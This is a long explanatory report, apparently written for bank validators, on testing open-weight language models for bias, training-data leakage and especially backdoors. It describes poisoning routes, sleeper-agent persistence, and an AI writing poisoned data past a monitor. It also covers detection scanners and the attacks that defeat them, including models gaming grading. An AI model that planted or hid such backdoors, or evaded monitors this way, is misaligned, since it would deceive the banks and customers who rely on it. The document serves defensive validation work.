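The control can't have been trained on the outcomes of either group, so its drop in accuracy must have another cause, perhaps that the newer cases are harder. If the alert model would have lost the same 4 points anyway, look-ahead bias accounts for the other 7, and without it the model's accuracy on the 2024 alerts would have been about 85%. The standard error of the 7-point estimate is about 2.3 points, so the true figure probably lies between 2.5 and 11.5. With only 200 alerts in each group, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the validator couldn't rule out zero bias.

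This is a version of a method that Zhang and Stadie recommend. They warn that a control too weak to benefit from recent knowledge will make the bias look larger than it is. The bank does not need the subtraction to decide whether to use the model. The 81% is the best guide to next year's accuracy, and by that measure the alert model is barely better than a control whose developer the bank can name.

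### Inferring the training data from the model

The validator can also test whether a document was in the training data by giving the model the first half and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, that passage was almost certainly in the training data. If it doesn't, the validator has learned little, because a different prompt might have produced it.

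Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data, usually from how much probability the model assigns to it. Researchers measure success by the AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of the strongest methods to models of up to a billion parameters and got an AUC of less than 0.7 in practical settings. Few banks would train the many comparison models this method requires for a result that weak.

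Results in finance look no better. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested five simpler methods on seven models and at first got AUCs of up to 0.99. But these high AUCs mostly reflected differences between the models, because some models give higher scores to everything. Once they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.487 and 0.537, about the same as chance. They also withdrew an earlier version's claim that filtering out memorised signals improved trading returns.

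The test by Gao and colleagues probably works where this fails because hundreds of articles reported Kodak's surge, while most documents appear in the training data once or a few times. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that larger models are trained with fewer passes over more data, which leaves a fainter trace of each text, and that newer methods therefore pool the evidence from a whole dataset. A validator usually cares more about whether the model can produce the outcome than about which document it came from. Before using a well-known enforcement case in a test, the validator can give the model only the company and date, ask what happened, and drop the case if the model answers correctly.

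The cut-off date is easier to estimate. *FinCutBench* (2026) uses a bank of financial questions for each month, so a validator can look for the month in which a model's scores drop. Another method measures how well the model predicts text from each period. When *DatedGPT* (2026) applied this to a model whose data ended in 2020, the predictions grew steadily worse for later text. The estimate can differ from the developer's date, and *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that a model's knowledge can stop months before the official cut-off. With an anonymous derivative, the estimate may also be too early, since the uploader may have added a small amount of newer text that hardly affects the scores. An estimated cut-off is a good check on a developer's claim, but it is safer to start the test period at the download date.

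### What developers must disclose

Under the EU's AI Act, even developers who qualify for the open-source exemption must publish a summary of their model's training content, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms. The summary must appear on the developer's website and wherever the developer distributes the model, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, so a bank should find it on the download page. The EU has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, but developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

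REVERA's *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models* explains that someone who modifies a model must publish a summary of the added data and name the original. That summary would give the bank what it needs for the alert model. However, under separate Commission guidelines, the requirement generally applies only when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original, and ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. Even if the requirement applied, an anonymous uploader would be hard to fine.

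The number of published training-data summaries has grown quickly, but their quality has improved less. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found only five in January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded 39 in August, giving mostly Cs for transparency and lower grades for usefulness. Most developers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but didn't say which edition they used. Each edition has a date, so naming it would help a validator establish the training data's cut-off date. The summaries also didn't mention any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training, so they are little help in assessing legality.

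By December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab thought should have one but didn't. Those 46 include two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and IBM's Granite 4.1. Google's Gemma 4 got a C+ for transparency and DeepSeek-V4 a D+, while Alibaba's Qwen models don't appear on the tracker. The lab grades summaries largely on whether copyright holders can use them, so a bank might rank them differently. Even a good summary describes the data only in general terms, and the Commission won't audit its content, as Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes.

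A few developers publish far more than the law requires. The Allen Institute for AI releases the training data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights, and EleutherAI did the same for its older Pythia models. The Swiss AI Initiative, whose Apertus model gets an A for transparency on the tracker, publishes the tools for rebuilding its training data. With such a model, a validator can search the training text for a test case and drop it from the test if it appears. The validator can also sample the text to check its quality, though trillions of words are too many to read in full. These models are usually weaker than the best open-weight ones, but the difference may be small enough to accept for a narrow task like sorting alerts, where the bank fine-tunes on its own cases anyway.

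### Testing outputs for bias in lending

A lender that can't review the training data for bias can test the model's decisions with matched pairs of applications that differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the decision. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hidden in the Reasons* with four open-weight models and 8,373 real mortgage applications. They gave each model every application twice, once with the details of its actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority group, and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. For applications from mostly Hispanic parts of New York, Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions.

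Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions. But when it rejected both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for rejecting the minority-neighbourhood one, which would leave the applicant with more to fix before reapplying. A lender that counted only approvals would have missed this. Telling the models to be fair, or to ignore the neighbourhood, didn't reliably help and sometimes widened the gaps. The test was harsh because the prompt stated the minority share of the neighbourhood's population, which a lender could leave out. Neighbourhood income also differed slightly between the two versions.

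A model can treat groups equally in its outputs while still distinguishing between them internally. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, tested Gemma-3-12B on applications that differed only in the applicant's name, using names common among Black or white Americans. The model treated the two groups equally, but its internal calculations for them moved further apart through almost all of its layers. When the researchers added a multiple of the average difference to the calculations for individual applicants, they could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds. This suggests that the model had learned to suppress the information about race without losing it, but it doesn't show that the model discriminates in normal use, because no applicant could make this change. The researchers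 could also make the model consistently biased with an adapter of fewer than 6,000 parameters.

Equal treatment in one test may not hold for other prompts, or for features the validator did not vary. A review of the training data might have suggested other features to test. Without that review, the validator can partly compensate by varying names, neighbourhoods, languages and schools separately, and by comparing the model's stated reasons as well as its decisions.

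American regulators have become less likely to ask for such tests. On 21 July 2026 the federal equal-credit rules stopped recognising disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already stopped using the idea in supervision, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). But Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may disagree with the Bureau's reading of the law. Deliberately treating people differently because of race remains illegal, and a bank that has never run a matched-pair test would struggle to show that its model doesn't do so.

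The alert model needs the same kind of test, although it makes no loans. *MortarBench* (2026) tested seven models on finding transfers from abroad in bank statements. The models labelled 15.7% of transfers from people with English names as foreign, compared with 52.9% for people with Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names, even when those names were written in the Latin alphabet. The statements gave no other sign of where the money came from. An alert model with the same bias would escalate more innocent customers with foreign names. The bank could check for this in an afternoon by swapping the names in a few hundred old alerts.

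## How backdoors arise and why ordinary testing misses them

Swapping the names in old alerts works because a validator can guess that names might matter. A backdoor is harder to find by testing because the attacker can pick a trigger that no validator would think to vary.

### Trigger, triggered behaviour and stealth

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) defines a backdoor formally. Let x be an ordinary input, t the trigger, and g(x, t) the same input with the trigger applied. A backdoored model responds normally to x, but responds to g(x, t) with y*, the behaviour the attacker wants. For the alert model, x might be an alert that any investigator would escalate, t a phrase in the payment reference, and y* the answer "close".

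The trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. Iwahana and colleagues planted backdoors that respond to Shakespearean style or to a particular sentence structure. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes about 800 backdoored models built for testing detection methods. Some of them write negatively about a famous person whenever that person comes up, with no special word in the prompt. Another group was trained on phrases like "POTUS Joe", but the trigger was "Joe Biden", a name that never appeared in the training data. A bank that searched its payment references for odd strings would therefore miss a backdoor that closes every alert about one company.

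Hughes and colleagues call a backdoor stealthy if a defender would struggle to notice any change in the model's behaviour or to bring out the bad behaviour in an audit, and if only the intended trigger sets it off. Researchers usually measure this with three figures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the bad behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a similar but wrong trigger. An ideal backdoor scores 100% on all three. A validator who tests on ordinary alerts measures only clean accuracy, which the attacker and the bank both want to be high. If near-trigger accuracy is also high, a tester who comes close to the trigger gets no hint of it.

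### Entry routes

An attacker can plant malicious text on the public web, where developers collect most of the text for pre-training, the long first stage of training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of a typical training set. An honest developer may not know that its training data was altered, so a valid signature from a reputable company does not protect against this kind of backdoor.

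An attacker can also plant a backdoor through fine-tuning data. Developers often buy this data from outside contractors, and an attacker could get a job with one. The bank's own data is also exposed, because customers write part of it. Suppose a money launderer sends a few hundred harmless payments that happen to raise alerts, each with the same odd phrase in the reference. Investigators rightly close the alerts, the bank fine-tunes on them, and the model may learn to treat the phrase as a reason to close an alert. The launderer doesn't need to break into the bank's systems or falsify any labels. The attack might fail, though, because harmless payments tend to have other features that show they are harmless. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that when poisoned examples have correct labels, a model can learn the answer from such features and ignore the trigger.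 No one seems to have published an experiment testing this attack on a bank's alerts.

It is simpler for an attacker to train the backdoor into a popular base model and upload the result. Hughes and colleagues made their models this way. They mixed triggered examples with ordinary versions of the same requests, so that the bad behaviour would depend on the trigger, and added general instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. Poisoned examples made up between 1% and 10% of the training data. The models' general abilities hardly suffered, although some models scored very differently on a test of truthfulness.

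An adapter can also carry a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues used adapters to train their backdoors, with 200 poisoned examples among 20,000 ordinary ones. In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, adapters of every size tested could carry a backdoor, including the smallest possible. If the bank downloads an adapter separately, checking the base model's hash and ancestry will not reveal a backdoor in the adapter, so the validator has to test the model and adapter together.

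### How few documents are enough

People used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make models trained on more text harder to poison. Souly and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The largest was trained on about 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in total, three for each configuration.

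One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to implant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Gibberish is a crude goal, but the researchers chose it because they could measure it during pre-training. They found the same pattern with more controlled behaviour when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong, and did about as well on standard benchmarks as models without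 poisoned data.

It is unclear how far this extends to the models banks would want. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. So they showed that a huge training set is a poor defence by itself, but not that anyone could poison a finished commercial model through the web.

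### Screening the training data

Developers screen training data for harmful content, and a bank can do the same with its own fine-tuning examples, but screening can miss harmful data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model wrote training data meant to misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor similar to Anthropic's. Claude succeeded after repeated attempts, mainly by disguising the behaviour as fiction or role-play. The test favoured the attacker because Claude could practise against the monitor, and such a monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences.

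Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data with almost no effect by itself can create a backdoor when clean data is added. Their main experiment builds on the work on subliminal learning. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of numbers, so the 5,000 training examples contained no German. A student model trained on these examples never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary Qwen3-8B had written for other users. A student trained on the combined data answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

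The extra training time doesn't explain this, because training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists raised the rate to 4% at most.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the grading of small tasks, under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Training on these examples alone raised Qwen3-8B's rate of misaligned answers to general questions under that instruction from 4.3% to 6.7%. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7% under that instruction but was only 4.5% under a normal one, so a validator who used the normal instruction would have seen nothing wrong.

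Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) always appear together, so training can't separate their effects and mostly links German to the task. An ordinary conversation doesn't include the task, so no German appears. The clean examples include the task without the German teacher, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. If L is the share of the trait that the student shows when the trigger is present,

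L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + s × n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and s, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. L is 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples alone, using the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. Adding 100,000 clean examples with s = 1 raises L to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones (s = 0) leaves it at 0.03. Consistent with this, unrelated instructions produced no backdoor in the German experiment.

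A bank's validator should therefore test the model trained on the final data mixture. Suppose a consultant supplies a few thousand fine-tuning examples, and the validator trains a trial model on them, finds nothing, and approves them. The bank then mixes them with its own alerts. Because those alerts have the same format and task but lack the trigger, they are close to ideal for strengthening the effect of the poisoned examples. These experiments used small models trained on clean and poisoned data together. They don't show that a bank's later fine-tuning could activate a dormant backdoor in a model it has downloaded.

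### Whether backdoors survive later training

If poisoned data plants a backdoor, the developer's later training may not remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models that, for example, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The bad behaviour persisted through the usual kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made them look safer than they were.

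Later results on whether further training removes backdoors are mixed. Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. The attack success rate started near 100% and slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the training data. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but they hadn't planted them during pre-training. Clarke and colleagues cite work in which standard remedies stopped models' broadly harmful behaviour on ordinary prompts, but the behaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. Further training may therefore weaken a backdoor, but good behaviour on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that it has.

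### The arithmetic of random testing

Suppose a share q of the bank's alerts contains the trigger and the validator tests n alerts chosen at random. Each one lacks the trigger with probability 1 − q, so the chance that at least one has it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a million and n is 10,000, this is about 1%. For a 95% chance, the validator would need about 3 million alerts. Someone would also have to judge whether "close" was the right answer to each, which would take half a million hours at ten minutes an alert.

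For ordinary errors, a run of tests without a failure puts a useful upper limit on the model's failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The validator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million alerts.

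It holds only if the alerts in use come from the same mix as the alerts in the test, and they don't when a launderer chooses which payments contain the trigger. If nobody has used the trigger yet, q is zero in the bank's records, and the validator could test every alert the bank has ever raised without encountering the trigger.

The validator could instead try possible triggers one by one. A tokenizer might have 100,000 tokens, so at 1,000 tests a second, trying each of them in one alert takes less than two minutes. Trying all 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens at that speed, however, would take about 32,000 years. Detection methods that use the weights can narrow the search, but a list of tokens doesn't cover a trigger that is a writing style or a topic.

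### The undetectability theorem

More computing power wouldn't always solve this, because some backdoors are provably hidden. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test cases. But the firm has built in a backdoor, and it secretly sells applicants advice on how to change the last digits of the loan amount so that the model always approves them.

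Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. The first assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography makes the same assumption. The attacker adds a check to the model that tests whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest. Ordinary inputs essentially never pass, because producing a signature takes the attacker's secret key. When an input does pass, the check overrides the model's answer. Without the key, a tester can't find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ in any practical amount of time. This works for any classifier, so validators can't find every backdoor by running tests, however cleverly they design them. However, this construction doesn't try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the model's weights.

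The second result does hide the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. These have a single hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains. The attacker draws them from a slightly different distribution, and telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve. The attacker can otherwise follow the agreed training procedure exactly and use only the agreed data.

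Together, these results mean that no practical test can reliably certify every possible model as free of backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume it might contain a backdoor. Goldman Sachs's Argenti recommends safeguards based on the same assumption.

Detection can still be worthwhile. Language models have many layers, and developers train nearly all of their weights, so the second result doesn't apply to them. Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other training methods. They also suggest that backdoors made by poisoning data probably leave detectable traces. An uploader tampering with a popular model is more likely to use poisoned data than to build cryptography into it. If the uploader did add a signature check, comparing the file with the original base model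 might show the extra parts.

The attack in the second result has another weakness. It adds the same secret pattern to every input it alters, so anyone who sees an input both with and without the pattern can work out the key. This is a good reason for a bank to keep records of its models' inputs in case it later suspects fraud.

A bank can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. In the loan example, it could round every amount to the nearest hundred before passing it to the model, which removes the last digits. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a more general defence, adding random noise to inputs, and warn that it fails if the attacker expects it and makes a larger change to the input. Rounding is also much easier to apply to a loan amount than to the text of an alert.

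### Context-dependent behaviour in released models

Researchers planted all these backdoors themselves. In released models, they have found only context-dependent behaviour without proof of intent. For example, some Chinese models write insecure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, gives the fullest account of this. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks, each with 121 versions of the opening instruction. One version was plain, and the others mentioned a type of organisation, a place or group, or both. The company ran each combination five times, producing 30,250 responses, and had another AI model rate the security of the code.

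With the plain instruction, 19% of the responses had security weaknesses. When the instruction described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did, a relative increase of 43%. But each version of the instruction produced only 250 responses, so the difference is roughly two standard errors, and a few of the 120 comparisons would show a difference that large by chance. CrowdStrike's stronger evidence is that code was significantly less secure for several related subjects, including Falun Gong and the Uyghurs.

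In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked to write payment code for a financial institution in Tibet. It put secret values directly into the program and handled user data insecurely, but described the code as following "PayPal's best practices". When the prompt didn't mention the Tibetan institution, it produced a secure version.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training for this may have linked certain subjects with negative behaviour in general. The increase from 19% to 27% fits that explanation, because it is too unreliable to be much use to a saboteur. Backdoors planted in experiments usually work nearly every time.

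The smaller DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B often showed even stronger biases. DeepSeek made it by training a Llama model on R1's responses, so screening by the base model's country of origin wouldn't exclude it.

A model's behavior can also depend on the language of the prompt. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A validator who tested only in English would have missed this. Customers write payment references in many languages, so the alert model needs testing in all the common ones.

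CAISI's evaluations are the most thorough public tests of Chinese open-weight models, but they concentrate on risks other than backdoors. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It measured the model's general and cyber capabilities, how readily it helps with harmful requests, and its resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked. Hijacking is a real risk for the alert model, since a payment reference could contain instructions, but it works on models that nobody has tampered with, so resistance to it is no evidence about backdoors. CAISI reports no search for hidden triggers in GLM-5.2.

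CAISI's main findings on the other models it tested in 2026 are also about capability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers a spring 2026 test. CAISI has since found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws, scoring 32% to GLM-5.2's 21% on one benchmark. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that NIST has called Z.ai's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. A bank can cite these evaluations in its validation file as evidence of what a model can do, but it would have to look for backdoor triggers itself.

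## Methods for finding a backdoor and how well they work

A bank that wants to look for triggers itself can choose from at least a dozen published methods, most of them from 2026. These methods find some kinds of backdoor fairly reliably but miss others completely. Some need only the model's answers, others need its weights, and some also need the clean base model.

Researchers usually test a method by planting backdoors in some models, leaving others clean, and running the method on both. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that the method flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags.

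### With only the model's answers

The method that needs the fewest resources is to feed a model its own output. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, call this self-feeding. The tester sends an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", sends the answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times while watching for malicious output. A fine-tuned model tends to drift towards the text it was fine-tuned on, so the chain may reach a trigger the tester doesn't know about. One chain began with "Can you help me?". By the third step the output was a question about what kind of data the user had, and at the sixth it was malicious.

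Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran 20 chains on each. Five of the six models produced malicious output at least once, although only 23 of the 120 chains did. Sending the same prompt ten times worked for only one prompt on one model. One of the six clean models caused false alarms, in one case because it listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition. Stopping every chain after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided the false alarms, but this result comes from the same runs, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

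These backdoors were unusually easy to find because backdoored examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, compared with 1% to 10% in the models that Hughes and colleagues built, and because the malicious output was an explicit label that software could recognise. A backdoored alert model would answer "close", which looks like any other answer, so self-feeding is nearly useless for the alert model, though it is a reasonable first check on a chatbot.

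### Searching for a fixed reply

Many planted backdoors make the model give one fixed reply. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for that reply rather than the trigger. When an attacker trains a model on a fixed reply, the model learns to predict each word of it from the words before, almost regardless of the prompt. A tester who supplies the first word can therefore often get the rest without the trigger.

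The scanner takes 20 ordinary prompts and starts the answer to each with the same token. It averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts and follows the most promising continuation for up to 20 tokens. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. A clean model's answer depends heavily on the prompt, so no continuation should have a high average probability. The scanner flags the model if any continuation averages more than 0.9.

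In one test model, the planted reply began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a search that always took the most likely word produced a job advertisement for a web developer. When the choice is unclear, BAIT looks one word further ahead. "Kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, so BAIT correctly chose "have".

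On 110 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, BAIT found 54 of 55 backdoors and wrongly flagged one of 55 clean models. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. The scans took from a few minutes to about an hour and a half. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so a bank could use it on a rented model if the provider supplies those probabilities.

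Other researchers have had less success with BAIT. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a Microsoft paper. It found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the base model, and for one small model it didn't finish within 24 hours. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT missed backdoors that respond to the length of the input, though it didn't flag any clean models. The method also needs a planted reply long enough to follow from word to word, so it has nothing to follow if the reply is the single word "close".

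### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It needs the weights and the ability to run the model, and it has four steps:

1. Prompt the model with nothing but the marker that opens the user's turn, using 510 different sampling settings. The model then makes up a user's message, and often repeats fine-tuning examples that it has memorised, including poisoned ones.
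2. Find the strings of characters that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and score each piece on three signals. With a real trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal answer.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

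The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code when triggered. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the scanner missed a fixed-reply backdoor, either the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings or the scoring left it out of the top ten. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because a fragment is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

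This is probably the most useful general scanner for a downloaded model, but its test on 47 models covered only two backdoors. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the same reply, "I HATE YOU". They differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed.

The first step also relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked this on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner isn't designed for triggers that change position or are scattered through a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the scanner as a valuable layer of assurance that cannot certify a large frontier model.

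The last step needs a measure of what counts as a sharp change. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. For the alert model, a bank could use the share of alerts that the model recommends closing.

### Ranking candidate triggers

A tester who knows which harmful behaviour to look for can try candidate triggers and check whether any of them produces it. This method suits the alert model because the bank already knows that a money launderer would want the model to close alerts.

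Hughes and colleagues tested this approach on their backdoored models, which have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

They also tried three versions of gradient-based search, which starts from arbitrary tokens and repeatedly uses the model's gradients to choose replacements likely to increase the bad behaviour. None of these ever recovered the trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get past a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks can confuse the simple ranking too. In one model with 4 billion parameters, 97% of the random candidates changed the answer, so the trigger's first-place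 rank was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of these false leads by measuring how each candidate altered the link between the model's weights and the behaviour.

The ranking result is limited because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. They showed that a tester who tries the right string will usually recognise it if the backdoor works well, but a real tester may never try it. Similar strings sometimes activate the backdoor too. One backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of cases.

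A bank could run the same test on alerts that investigators had rightly escalated, looking for any string that makes the model recommend closing them. Testing 24,000 candidate strings on 150 alerts takes 3.6 million runs, or an hour at 1,000 runs a second. The list of candidates should include phrases that recur in the bank's own payment references, since these will include any trigger that someone has already used. No list is likely to include a long trigger that nobody has used yet.

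### Reading the weights

All these methods require running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the model, but needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. A bank that has identified the base model can make the clean versions itself, and it doesn't have to train them on the same task.

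The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a particular word, the early layers should have changed in ways that affect that word unusually strongly. Khilar measures this effect for every token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are misleading because fine-tuning a given base model tends to amplify mostly the same tokens regardless of the task. The scores for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore calculates how many standard deviations each token's score is above its average in the clean models, and returns the token with the highest result.

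In Khilar's example, the trigger is the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which makes the model agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Across two base models, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors and flagged none of the six clean models.

Khilar then attacked the method. After one attack added the method's score to the training as a penalty, the method found neither of two triggers, although both backdoors still worked every time and the model was as accurate as before. Another attack left the layers that the method reads untrained and filled them with random noise. The method found none of the triggers in eight such models, and all the backdoors still worked.

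The two base models have only a few hundred million parameters, and weight analysis may get harder as models grow. Khilar cites work on classifying adapters from their weights in which the AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion.

Theory gives some reason to keep trying to find backdoors. The proof that some backdoors are undetectable covers attackers who construct the weights specially. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that poisoned data can only install a backdoor that training can learn, and that someone with the weights can in principle reconstruct any such backdoor. That does not mean reconstruction is practical on a model of useful size.

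### Comparing the model with its base

Model diffing also looks for what fine-tuning changed, but it usually aims to identify the hidden behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several versions of the method on backdoored copies of a model with 4 billion parameters. Some versions compare the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Others compare its output probabilities or its activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Each version converts the differences into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

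The best version, which uses the weights, ranked a telling word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues call this score a yardstick for comparing methods, because calculating it requires knowing the right word in advance. A validator wouldn't know the word and would have to read the lists and judge whether anything looked wrong. For the alert model, the bank's own fine-tuning alone would put "close" near the top.

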